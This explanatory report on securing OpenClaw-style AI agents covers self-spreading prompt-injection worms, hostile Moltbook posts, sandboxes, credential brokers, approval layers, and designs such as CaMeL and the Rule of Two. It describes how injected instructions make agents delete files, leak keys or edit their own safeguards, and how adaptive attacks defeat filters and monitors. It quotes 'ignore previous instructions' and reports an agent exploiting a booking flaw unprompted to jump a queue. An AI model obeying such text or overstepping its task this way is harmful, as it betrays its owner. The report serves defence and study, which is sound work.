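The other experiment is closer to an open network. Agents with files modelled on OpenClaw's met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved. Ideologies survived for up to ten hops from agent to agent but often changed. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the computer's operating system. Instructions to copy the text word for word helped prevent such changes.

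The team also spread instructions for specific actions, such as creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency, deleting the user's files or running an unknown install script. An agent that had saved the instructions in SOUL.md passed them on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% if it had saved them elsewhere. At 55%, an agent needs to meet only two others for R to exceed 1. Instructions to steal secrets were harder to spread. The researchers tried repeatedly to create a version that worked on Haiku 4.5 and failed, though they had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

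Sonnet 4.6 was immune even when the researchers wrote the instructions into its SOUL.md. It deleted them and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. On a network with many different models, *c* is an average across them, and a worm that works on only one model has fewer agents that can spread it.

A third study, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), followed populations of 30 agents. The attack reached 90–100% of agents on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 77–97% on Kimi K2.6, and 60–80% on GPT-5.6 Luna. The number of infected agents grew by about one every two time steps (every two to three on Luna), instead of doubling. The researchers attribute this to agents seldom exchanging material, which suggests that infrequent contact can limit a worm's spread even when most agents are vulnerable.

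| Experiment | Agents | Result | Hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wei and colleagues | Several OpenClaw installations on one computer | 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded | Up to 5, the limit of the test |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding team | 6 | Depended on the model and the ideology | 1 or 2 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chain | Pairs of OpenClaw-like agents | 55% of meetings if the instructions were in SOUL.md | Up to 10 |
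| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 30 in each population | 60–100% infected | 3–8 in the longest chains |

### Do warnings help?

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to SOUL.md that warned agents about self-spreading ideas. Infections almost stopped, even after the researchers revised the attacks to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded an infected one to remove the instructions from its files.

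Zhang, Wei and colleagues had less success. Their strictest rules barred agents from changing their own files because of a message, web page or skill, but the worm's success rate fell only from 65% to 37%. The models often read both the rule and the attacker's instructions in AGENTS.md and followed whichever was more specific. The two teams used different models and attacks, so it's hard to tell how much the wording of the warning mattered. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but the owner shouldn't rely on it alone.

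### From the laboratory to real networks

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also estimated how far their worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw installations. They assumed that each agent has five contacts per round and multiplied this by the worm's success rates, which gave a reproduction number (R) of 2.0 to 4.2. If owners cleaned 5% of the infected agents in each round, at least 95% of all agents would eventually be infected. Even if owners cleaned half in each round, 37–58% would be infected.

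This projection is much less reliable than the experiment. It treats all 40,000 agents as equally connected, although many personal assistants presumably never talk to a stranger's agent. It also assumes that each contact offers the same opportunity for long, repeated persuasion as in the laboratory. The researchers expect a real worm to spread more slowly, because people might notice it and other messages would distract the agents.

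Papadopoulos and colleagues tested some of these obstacles on a local copy of Moltbook. The method that had worked on pairs of agents failed there. Agents trusted a social media post less than a direct message, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. Even when a post infected the first agent, that agent's own posts on the subject were too vague to infect other agents. The team achieved moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, with a post that got agents to run a script. The script overwrote SOUL.md, so the agents no longer had to copy anything accurately.

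The researchers also examined activity on the real Moltbook and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. As of August 2026, self-copying prompts are a demonstrated exploit, but researchers have not confirmed an outbreak on Moltbook. These findings don't cover private chat groups or company networks, where outsiders can't look for copies.

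### What researchers counted on Moltbook

Several teams have tried to measure how much of Moltbook's content was hostile. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched for words and patterns typical of attacks. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, used a language model to label posts as benign, toxic, manipulative or malicious, and a security expert then reviewed those labelled malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts labelled by two experts, then gave every other post or comment the label of the group it most resembled.

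| Study | Content classified | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents over 9 days | 15,915 attacks |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts over 17 days | 18.28% harmful, including 1.48% malicious |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, from 40 days of data | 27.6% harmful, including 7.2% malicious |

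10a Labs and Zerhoudi et al. define malicious content in almost the same words, but the share of malicious content found by one is nearly five times that found by the other. The longer period and the inclusion of comments in one dataset may explain part of the difference. The method probably matters too, since a harmless post about stolen API keys may closely resemble a post that tries to steal them.

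Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 61.5% of the attacks they found as API injection, 31.9% as social engineering (manipulating the reader instead of exploiting a technical flaw) and 3.7% as prompt injection. These shares are a poor guide to which attacks are most dangerous. The 3.7% comes to about 590 items, but a separate scan by the same team found 5,105 matches for manipulative phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", though a post warning agents about such a phrase would also match. The paper's example of prompt injection is a post with code for cheating Moltbook's voting system, which isn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Its main example of social engineering is an essay urging agents to free themselves from humans.

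The team also reports that attack posts scored six times higher on average than normal ones, and concludes that the site rewarded attacks. But four posts had scores of about 586,000 to 731,000, and if the average includes all four, they account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. The highest score is also 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. Somebody had probably abused the voting system, so the scores don't show that agents liked the posts.

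10a Labs found 74 classes of malicious activity, which are groups of similar posts rather than separate techniques. They include fake trading signals, cryptocurrency scams and predictions that civilisation will collapse. Some posts would be dangerous to an agent that followed them, because they asked it to install an untrusted skill, run a command from an unknown server, reveal API keys, or send all its model requests through a stranger's server, which could then read and change them.

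The company also found two spam campaigns, both on 31 January, in which two accounts that probably belonged to one person published 7,179 posts. One campaign published 4,999 posts in one minute. The other used 1,884 posts that imitated system commands to make agents upvote and follow. The largest group of malicious posts contained only about 207, so the company's classifier had apparently put most of those 1,884 posts in another category. The 1.48% is therefore not a reliable measure of prompt injection on Moltbook, since it seems to omit most of one of the clearest examples.

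A few accounts produced much of the harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced 20.5% of it to ten of 30,528 accounts. Their count of harmful content includes toxic and manipulative posts as well as malicious ones, so those ten accounts didn't necessarily carry out a fifth of the attacks. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) similarly found that ten agents wrote 24% of the political propaganda, which made up 1% of 673,127 posts.

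This concentration is weak evidence against a large worm, which would leave a few copies on each of many accounts. Identical posts from many accounts don't prove that a worm is spreading, either. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names, and attribute such patterns to groups of accounts with one owner. Because almost every agent belonged to a different X account, Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no such groups. But 71% of those X accounts had a default picture and no description, so one person could easily have created many of them.

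### Hostile posts, human authors and actual victims

All these studies count hostile posts, which are attempted attacks. To detect spreading, researchers also need to know who wrote each post and why. A hostile post may come from a human attacker using an agent's account, an agent following its owner's orders, or an agent hijacked by another post. All three are dangerous to readers, but only the third is evidence of a worm.

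Replies are a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classified 4.9% of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive. The 4.9% figure is not a reliable value for *c* in the model, because an agent can agree in its reply without acting, and one that sends its owner's key to an attacker may not reply at all. The figure also excludes agents that read the post and did not reply.

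Jose and colleagues came closer to measuring whether content spreads. They classified 6.6% of the comments under political propaganda posts as political propaganda, compared with 2.1% of those under ordinary posts. Most of the other comments were neutral, so the researchers saw only limited evidence that agents amplified the message. Even this difference may be due to agents that already had political instructions from their owners and looked for such posts.

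None of the studies examined the computers of agents that had read hostile posts, and 10a Labs states that it did not try to measure how many were compromised. To measure this, researchers would need logs of what the agents did, or a harmless instruction that makes compliance visible. Somebody ran such a test on Moltbook by hiding a request for agents to reply with the word "pineapple" and their username. Dividing the number of agents that obeyed by the number that read the post would give a real value of *c* for a harmless request, but probably only Moltbook's own records could show how many read it.

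## Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Every defence described so far sometimes fails, so an owner also has to limit what the agent can do when an attack succeeds. Much of the practical evidence comes from IBM Research, where Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues broke into two proprietary agent products during security tests in 2025. Their paper, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), describes how they did it and analyses OpenClaw's design as of February 2026.

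### A separate account or machine

An agent that runs under its own user account can't normally open the owner's documents or saved passwords. Running it on a separate computer, owned or rented, gives more protection, because malware that takes over that computer still hasn't reached the owner's. The Information describes Genspark Claw, a commercial product that runs the agent on a virtual computer in Microsoft's cloud, which should in theory contain any damage.

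Neither arrangement protects the services the owner connects to the agent, such as the private email that some owners gave an agent on its own Mac Mini. A separate account also fails if it can act as administrator without a password. Eykholt and colleagues note that a hijacked OpenClaw session on such a computer could change users' passwords and keep control of the machine. Separation also takes money or set-up time, and the owner has to copy over every file the agent needs.

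People who share an agent also need to be separated from one another. OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator per gateway. It advises people who don't trust each other to use separate gateways and credentials, ideally under separate user accounts or on separate machines. The United Nations University warns that a shared OpenClaw installation by default puts all conversations into one context, so one user's files and API keys become visible to another. The university built a version in which each person signs in to their own workspace.

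### What a sandbox leaves outside

OpenClaw can run the agent's commands and file operations in an isolated Docker container. According to OpenClaw's official guide, *Sandboxing*, the container has no network connection by default and doesn't inherit API keys from the gateway. It also has its own workspace instead of the agent's real one, so a hijacked agent that looked there for the owner's tax return wouldn't find it.

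The owner has to turn sandboxing on. The guide's short example uses a mode called "non-main", which sandboxes group chats and other side sessions but runs the main session directly on the computer. Heartbeats run in the main session by default, so an owner who copied the example would leave the agent unprotected when it reads an inbox or a forum unattended. A mode called "all" sandboxes the main session as well.

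The gateway always stays outside the sandbox and delivers the agent's chat messages, so an agent in a container without a network connection can still send private text to somebody on Telegram. Owners can also let chosen commands run outside the sandbox. In its packaged documentation from June, OpenClaw calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but says it limits the harm when a model does something dumb.

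Using the sandbox is awkward, which may be why many owners leave it off. Package installations fail without a network connection, the default container lacks Node (software that some skills need), and the owner has to supply each skill's API keys separately. Deciding how much access the agent should have to the real workspace is harder. With read-only access, the agent can't save notes there, but with write access, a hijacked agent can rewrite its own standing instructions.

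A container must also be configured correctly to keep other data out of reach. One product in the IBM tests, an assistant that fixed bugs in code on GitHub, ran in a container from which the testers could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories. The other product let users build their own agents, and its containers kept files from earlier sessions, which another user might then have read.

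### Settings the agent cannot change

Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw typically runs with its owner's privileges and can reach its own program files and settings. An injected instruction could therefore lead an unsandboxed agent to edit its configuration and disable its protections one by one. They call this attack theoretical and did not carry it out, but they consider it a deeper problem than the control-page flaw CVE-2026-25253, because a program that can act as the user can change whatever the user can change.

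OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the gateway's settings, and the tool must refuse to change any setting on a protected list. A later advisory, OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, disclosed a weakness in this protection: the maintainers kept the list by hand, and it fell behind as the number of settings grew. A hijacked model with access to the tool could have permanently changed how commands ran, how the gateway used proxies and where it forwarded credentials. A list of the settings that the model *may* change would have been safer, because a forgotten setting would have stayed locked.

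Keeping the settings under a different user account is safer still, because nothing running as the agent can then write to them. This wouldn't stop a thief with the gateway's token, who can change settings through the gateway, as in the takeover described earlier. It would also prevent owners from setting up the agent by talking to it, a selling point of OpenClaw 2.0, which the project released on 30 August 2026. TechSpot reports that the new version drops most configuration from the installation and lets owners finish the setup in conversation with the agent.

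### Limits on outgoing connections

Both products in the IBM tests let the agent's code connect freely to outside addresses. The testers used this to open a reverse shell, a connection from the hijacked machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. A firewall that allowed connections to only a few named services would have blocked the reverse shell, along with most malware downloads and uploads of stolen files.

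Such a firewall checks where data goes, so it misses theft through a permitted service. An agent that can reach its owner's mail provider can email a stolen file to anyone, and one that can reach Moltbook can post it. An agent can also leak data through chat. OpenClaw's *Security* states that an agent with the messaging tool can by default write to other conversations and other chat services, though the owner can restrict this. Browsers are also hard to confine. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for version 2.0, lists popups, background requests and some redirects among the traffic its browser checks don't cover.

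Restricting an agent to a fixed list of destinations barely limits its usefulness if it has one job. But an agent that compares flights or does research needs to visit sites that nobody listed in advance, and a hijacked agent can send out stolen data in any web address it loads.

### Three ways to hold the key to a mailbox

OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 gives the example of an agent that watches its owner's inbox for emails from the children's school and reports anything important on Telegram. If the model follows instructions in a hostile email, the damage depends on how the agent accesses the mailbox. It might use a key stored in a file, a short-lived key with limited permissions, or a broker. A broker is a separate program that holds the key, adds it to the agent's requests and passes back the replies, so the model never sees the key.

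| Access to the mailbox | Can the attacker steal the key? | What the attacker can do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in a file | Yes | Read, send and delete mail from any computer | When the owner cancels the key |
| Read-only key that lasts an hour | Yes | Read all mail from any computer | When the key expires, unless the agent leaks the next one |
| Broker without rules | No | Read, send and delete mail through the agent | When the owner stops the agent |
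| Broker that permits only reading the school's emails | No | Read the school's emails through the agent | When the owner stops the agent |

If the key is stored in a file, an attacker who has copied it no longer needs the agent, so switching the agent off doesn't help. The owner has to discover the theft and cancel the key at the mail provider. By then the attacker may have requested password resets for the owner's other accounts and collected the links from the inbox.

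The hour-long key prevents the attacker from writing to people as the owner. But a script can copy a lot of mail in an hour, and the attacker needs only read access to get a password reset link. The one-hour limit also helps only if the agent can't reach the credential used to obtain new keys. Many programs store this credential as a long-lived refresh token, and a thief who finds it in the same folder as the key can keep renewing access. How narrowly access can be restricted also depends on the provider, which may offer read-only access to a whole mailbox but not to one sender's messages.

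With a broker, the attacker can still misuse the key without stealing it. The hostile email could tell the agent to search for messages containing "password" and forward them to an outside address. Both requests go to the correct mail service, so a broker that checks only the destination adds the key to both. But the misuse has to pass through the agent, and the broker can record every request and refuse those the job doesn't need. Under the strictest rule in the table, the attacker would get only some school newsletters. However, somebody has to write such rules for each service and revise them whenever the agent gets a new job.

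OpenClaw 2.0 includes a broker of the simpler kind. The owner marks a credential as protected and lists the destinations it may go to, and the gateway inserts it into encrypted web requests to those destinations. If the owner instead marks a credential as readable by the agent, any command that receives it can print it or send it elsewhere.

The protection has two gaps. OpenClaw's local store for these credentials isn't encrypted and relies on file permissions, so an unsandboxed agent running as the same user could probably read the protected keys directly from the disk. The broker also doesn't work for containers, according to the release notes, so an owner may have to choose between hiding the key from the model and isolating the agent's commands in a container. Keeping the keys in the password manager 1Password, which version 2.0 also supports, avoids the unencrypted local store. OpenClaw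 can ask the owner before it uses a key from 1Password, but the owner then has to be available.

### Human approval and how well it has worked

Approval is meant to catch a harmful action just before it happens. In OpenClaw 2.0, an approval applies to one exact request, and permission to repeat a command can be limited to the same arguments and folder. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw checks that the script hasn't changed since the owner reviewed it. An attacker therefore can't easily turn permission for a harmless command into permission for a harmful one, although other software the script relies on may still change.

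Approval can fail because the software doesn't ask or because the person gives the wrong answer. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested mainly the software. They wrote 47 attack scenarios in six categories:

- disguising a command by encoding it
- reaching files outside the permitted folder
- hiding instructions in a document
- tampering with software or tools that the agent trusts
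- misleading the agent or wasting its resources
- gaining or using more access than the task requires

Each scenario was run on OpenClaw with six models, first without and then with an added approval layer. The layer let known-safe commands through, checked the rest for suspicious patterns and intent, and required approval for anything of medium risk or higher.

| Model | Attacks blocked without the layer | Attacks blocked with the layer |
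|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the approval layer. Across all six models, 156 attacks got past the model, and the layer stopped only 18 of them, or about one in nine. Shan and colleagues did not test the layer with real people and leave that to future work. Since the layer refuses any request that nobody answers, every attack it sent for approval was presumably counted as if a person had rejected it. With real people, the layer could only have stopped the same number of attacks or fewer.

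The layer missed some plainly dangerous actions. In one scenario, a file the agent had to summarise contained instructions to send the computer's environment variables, which often include API keys, to an outside server. Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused, but Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed the instructions even with the layer on. The layer also checks each command separately, so an attacker can split a harmful task into steps that look harmless.

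In the study, only 17% of attempts to escape the "sandbox" failed. But that sandbox was just a folder the agent was supposed to stay in, and without the layer nothing prevented it from leaving. The figure also comes from only three scenarios. It shows that models will cross a boundary that exists only as a convention, but it doesn't measure how well a real container works. Shan and colleagues themselves recommend containers.

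Lists of permitted commands failed in the IBM tests as well. The GitHub assistant could run only commands that its developers considered safe, but two of these had little-known features for starting other programs. One of those features required confirmation, which the attackers' instructions supplied.

People can also approve an attack because they can't see it. The assistant started work when a developer tagged a bug report, and its makers argued that the tag meant consent to everything the assistant did next. The IBM team hid instructions in a link with no visible text. The model received the full source text, but the developer saw only an ordinary bug report with some blank space, so even a careful reader would have approved the attack. An approval request should therefore show the exact action the agent will take, instead of relying on the owner to judge the material that led to it.

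Many people worry about approval fatigue, the tendency to accept repeated requests without reading them, but neither study measured it. The available evidence is indirect. For example, many owners switched off the control page's check on unencrypted connections. Version 2.0 also reduces the number of requests, so the maintainers evidently expect owners to find frequent ones tiresome. It lets an owner approve a recurring task once, skips approval for some read-only commands, and offers a full-access mode without OpenClaw's prompts.

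Each of these changes takes less of the owner's attention but removes a chance to catch an attack. An owner who gets 20 approval requests a day answers 600 a month, and perhaps none of them is hostile. It seems better to require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, and to let the agent do the rest in a sandbox without asking.

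### Logs the agent cannot edit

A log helps the owner recover from an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. It shows which keys to cancel, which messages went out, and when someone planted a false entry in the agent's memory, so the owner can restore a clean version. The log should be on another machine or in a service that lets the agent add entries but not change them, because an agent with full access to its own computer could delete a log kept there.

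The IBM tests show that ordinary monitoring can miss a hijacked agent. One company's systems looked for suspicious outside addresses and raised no alarm, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. Some of the agents' requests and results weren't logged. Even a log that nobody can alter may mislead its reader, because it contains text that attackers wrote. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists this as a separate risk.

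Complete logs also create a privacy problem, because they hold another copy of the owner's mail and files that a thief could steal. OpenClaw 2.0 records who approved an action and what happened to a message, but its message history leaves out the text. This protects private conversations but makes it harder to find the sentence that hijacked the agent.

### OpenClaw 2.0 and its rivals

OpenClaw 2.0 offers better protection than the version that became popular in January, but owners have to turn much of it on. Commands still run directly on the computer by default. A new setting limits each session to reading, to the workspace or to approved actions, but sessions from before the upgrade keep their old permissions. The control page now discards the saved password when somebody changes the gateway address to one that needs different credentials, which should make theft through a link harder.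 Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer refuses to put a gateway on the network without authentication, so new owners are less likely to repeat the mistake that exposed many gateways. It also reports that the browser now keeps an unencrypted copy of recent conversation text to start faster.

The Register criticised the release the next day for making OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default. It objected to the optional sandbox, the unencrypted credential store, and shared sessions with no network or file-system boundaries between users. If an agent is hijacked, the most serious of these problems is that the sandbox is optional. Encrypting the store would protect the credentials on a stolen disk or backup, but a gateway that starts without a password must keep the decryption key on the same machine, where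 the agent might find it too. The complaint about easier installation also has some merit, since one of the project's own maintainers had warned in January that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for people who don't understand the command line.

The project's security page, which doesn't mention the review, claims that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults" and that owners who keep them are well protected. The listed defaults are real. The gateway accepts only local connections (except in the ready-made container images, which accept connections from the network), strangers who message the agent get a pairing code, and groups need permission. But these defaults control who can talk to the agent, and a hostile email can reach it without a pairing code. The Register's main complaint was about what the agent can do once somebody has fooled it.

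Several competitors are instead built around isolation. NanoClaw, by the software engineer Gavriel Cohen, runs every agent in its own Linux container, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat discloses that Cohen and his brother also run a public relations firm whose clients it often covers. NemoClaw, presented in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*, installs OpenClaw and a secure runtime with a single command. Of the 31 projects that Li and colleagues list, including OpenClaw, about five advertise sandboxing or isolation. These are product descriptions, not test results. If agents ran in containers by default, owners wouldn't have to choose isolation themselves, which most probably never do. But a NanoClaw agent with the key to its owner's mailbox could still forward the mail.

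### Government restrictions

In March 2026, the Chinese government moved to stop state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using OpenClaw, including on office computers. It cited the risk that agents would delete or leak data, and their energy consumption. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built around the software, and companies such as Tencent offered their own OpenClaw services.

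The two policies conflict less than they appear to. Banning agents from office computers is a crude form of separation that keeps them away from state files and bank records while people experiment elsewhere. It works even if nobody knows how to configure a sandbox. But it does little about an employee who connects a work account to an agent at home, and it blocks safe uses along with dangerous ones. A rule that allowed agents only in isolated environments with limited credentials would be more precise, but inspectors would find compliance much harder to check than whether a program is installed.

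### Can a restricted agent still be useful?

The usual objection to these limits is that they remove what people want from an agent. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that such systems become more fun and interesting, and more dangerous, as they get more access. OpenClaw's announcement illustrates the benefit of access with an example in which the owner's brother asks by message which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the owner's email and sends him the answer. To do this, the agent has to read mail, open messages and write to other people. Approving each step could take the owner as much effort as searching for the receipt.

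A good reply is in the same announcement, where OpenClaw itself says the agent that watches for school emails is already useful with one inbox and one place to report to. TechSpot found that many of those who still use OpenClaw give it similarly narrow jobs, such as monitoring an inbox, scanning a home network on a schedule or organising films and music. Its report is based on forum posts, so it may miss people who use the agent more ambitiously and don't write about it. These narrow jobs suit tight limits. If the school agent can send messages only to its owner, a hostile email can make it report something false or stay silent, but the agent can't send the mail to an attacker.

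Broad access can also cause harm without an attacker. TechSpot reports that an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class, and the agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it, unprompted, to jump the queue. Li and colleagues classify such misreadings of an owner's wishes as a separate risk. Limiting an agent's access would reduce the harm from both misreadings and hijacking.

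The objection is strongest for a general assistant that has to handle requests nobody foresaw. If such an assistant has free access to a person's accounts, no arrangement of sandboxes and brokers makes it safe to hijack. But an owner can set limits for each job instead of for the assistant as a whole, using one agent to read the school's emails and another, with no private data, to search the web. This takes more work to set up, and the owner has to carry some information between the agents by hand, which for the iPad question means copying one line from a receipt.

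## Separating instructions from untrusted data

An owner can manually separate strangers' text from private data by using one agent for private email and another for web searches. Several research teams have tried to build that separation into a single agent, so that it can use outside text as information without the text determining its actions. The more familiar defence is to detect hostile text and block it.

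### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter is usually a small language model that labels incoming text as safe or unsafe before the agent reads it. It is easy to add because the agent doesn't have to change. Developers often test filters on collections of known attacks, which shows only how well the filters recognise those attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, using attacks tailored to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For many of the injection tests, a program had a language model write variations of an attack, tried them out and built the next round from the best ones. When the defence was a filter, the program also received the filter's confidence score. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of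 the 12 defences, but in these tests most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

| Defence against injection | How it works | Successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% each |
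| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, the first two defences had let through as little as 1%. (AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks in simulated accounts, with attacks hidden in the data.)

MELON, a defence against injected instructions, runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarise what it has read. If the agent still tries to take the same action as in the first run, the instruction must have come from the outside text. An attacker who knew how MELON worked added a line telling any system summarising the text to ignore the instruction, so that the agent would not repeat the action in the second run.

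The filters failed because many successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages. One claimed that company policy required deleting a temporary file whenever somebody moved a meeting. A real company might have such a rule, so a filter strict enough to catch the message would also block legitimate ones.

The test favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and could see the filter's scores. A criminal writing to an unknown company has neither advantage. But PromptGuard is part of an open-source package, so anyone can practise against it. More than 500 people attacked the defences in an online contest, with less feedback than the attacking program had. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together succeeded in every scenario.

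Filters stopped nearly every attack in Anthropic's browser test, but the test doesn't show how they would perform against an attacker who had practised against them. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and an owner has little reason not to use them. But the designs below don't depend on recognising every hostile text, as filters do.

### One model plans, another reads

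In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models. The planner decides what to do and can use tools but never sees outside text, which goes to a reader that has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains that this separates choosing actions from processing untrusted data.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email Priya a summary.

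1. The planner receives the request and a list of tools, and asks for the file.
2. Ordinary software fetches the file and stores it under a name such as NOTES. The planner learns the name but not the contents.
3. The planner asks the reader to summarise NOTES.
4. The reader returns a summary, which the software stores as SUMMARY.
5. The planner requests an email to Priya containing SUMMARY, and the software inserts the text as it sends the message.

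If the notes contain a hidden order to forward the owner's mail, the reader model may well try to obey it. But the reader can only write text, and the planner model never sees the order, so at worst Priya receives a strange summary. The separation works even if neither model recognises the attack, which is its main advantage over a filter.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. Developers can easily violate this by accident. The planner can't check whether the file was the right one or the summary was any good, so a developer may be tempted to show it the summary. The summary can then pass the attacker's instructions to the planner, even if the reader has reworded them.

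### CaMeL: a plan written as code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, has the planner write the whole job as a short program before any tool runs. For the meeting notes, the program might look like this:

```
notes = find_file("Monday meeting notes")
summary = reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to="Priya", body=summary)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs these lines. For every value, it also records where the value came from and who may receive it. The summary inherits the notes' record, so it remains marked as text from that file. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the rules for that tool.

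The records matter because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. If the owner had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever took the notes, the program would have to get the address from the file. Anyone who could edit the file could insert their own address, and the program, running exactly as written, would email them the summary. A rule against sending private text to anyone not allowed to read it would stop the email.

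Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new one. The interpreter enforces this limit however persuasive the text is, whereas a success rate from a test applies only to the attacks in that test.

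The guarantee depends partly on honest tool descriptions. A malicious skill from ClawHub could put its instructions straight into the planner's input, and CaMeL would treat them as trusted. The rules and the interpreter must also be correct. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps in CaMeL's record-keeping. It can miss what a program reveals by *not* taking a branch, and a retry loop outside the interpreter could let an attacker extract a secret bit by bit. Both gaps leak information, but neither lets an attacker add an action to the plan.

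### What CaMeL costs

The planner has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so it fails at some tasks that an ordinary agent would complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CaMeL, describe the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest in the original AgentDojo tests.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that several agents solve together. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They first had to add exact descriptions of each tool's output, because CaMeL's planner can't look at a result to see its format.

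The researchers also measured security, on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1. On GPT-5.5, none of the 949 attacks worked even without CaMeL. This doesn't show that the best models no longer need such a design, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and the researchers warn that a stronger attacker might still succeed against GPT-5.5. The benchmark can therefore measure CaMeL's drawbacks on a good model, but not how much protection it adds.

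Their tests also had no rules about where data may go. In the banking part of AgentDojo, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's rules halved the number of tasks it completed. Much of the drop in completed tasks under full protection may therefore come from the rules rather than from the split between planner and reader.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, a method from the 1970s. A common version gives each value one label for how secret it is and another for how far it can be trusted. If software combines two values with secrecy *c* and trust *i*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

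(c₁, i₁) combined with (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

A summary of a private report and a public web page is therefore both private and untrusted. The software won't post it publicly, because it is private, and won't let it determine a payment, because it is untrusted. Having a model rewrite the text doesn't change the labels. Actions that depend on a value also inherit its labels, so if a payment goes ahead only when a web page contains a certain word, the software treats the payment as influenced by the page.

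These labels can also protect an agent that plans one step at a time. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier system, FIDES, which keeps one label for everything the planner has seen so far. After the planner reads a web page, FIDES blocks any tool call that requires trusted input. The agent can respond to what it finds, which is difficult with a fixed program, but its remaining tools may not be enough to finish the job.

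Garby and colleagues went further than either system by building a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is correct. Their agent withstood all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. In both failures, the plan had marked untrusted data as trustworthy, a step called endorsement. Agents need endorsement for everyday jobs such as paying an invoice, which comes from outside. The proof covers how labels move through the program, but not whether a particular invoice deserved to be trusted.

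### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no new programming language. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

If a job needs all three, it must have human supervision or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader, because C includes changes such as deleting a mailbox as well as sending data out.

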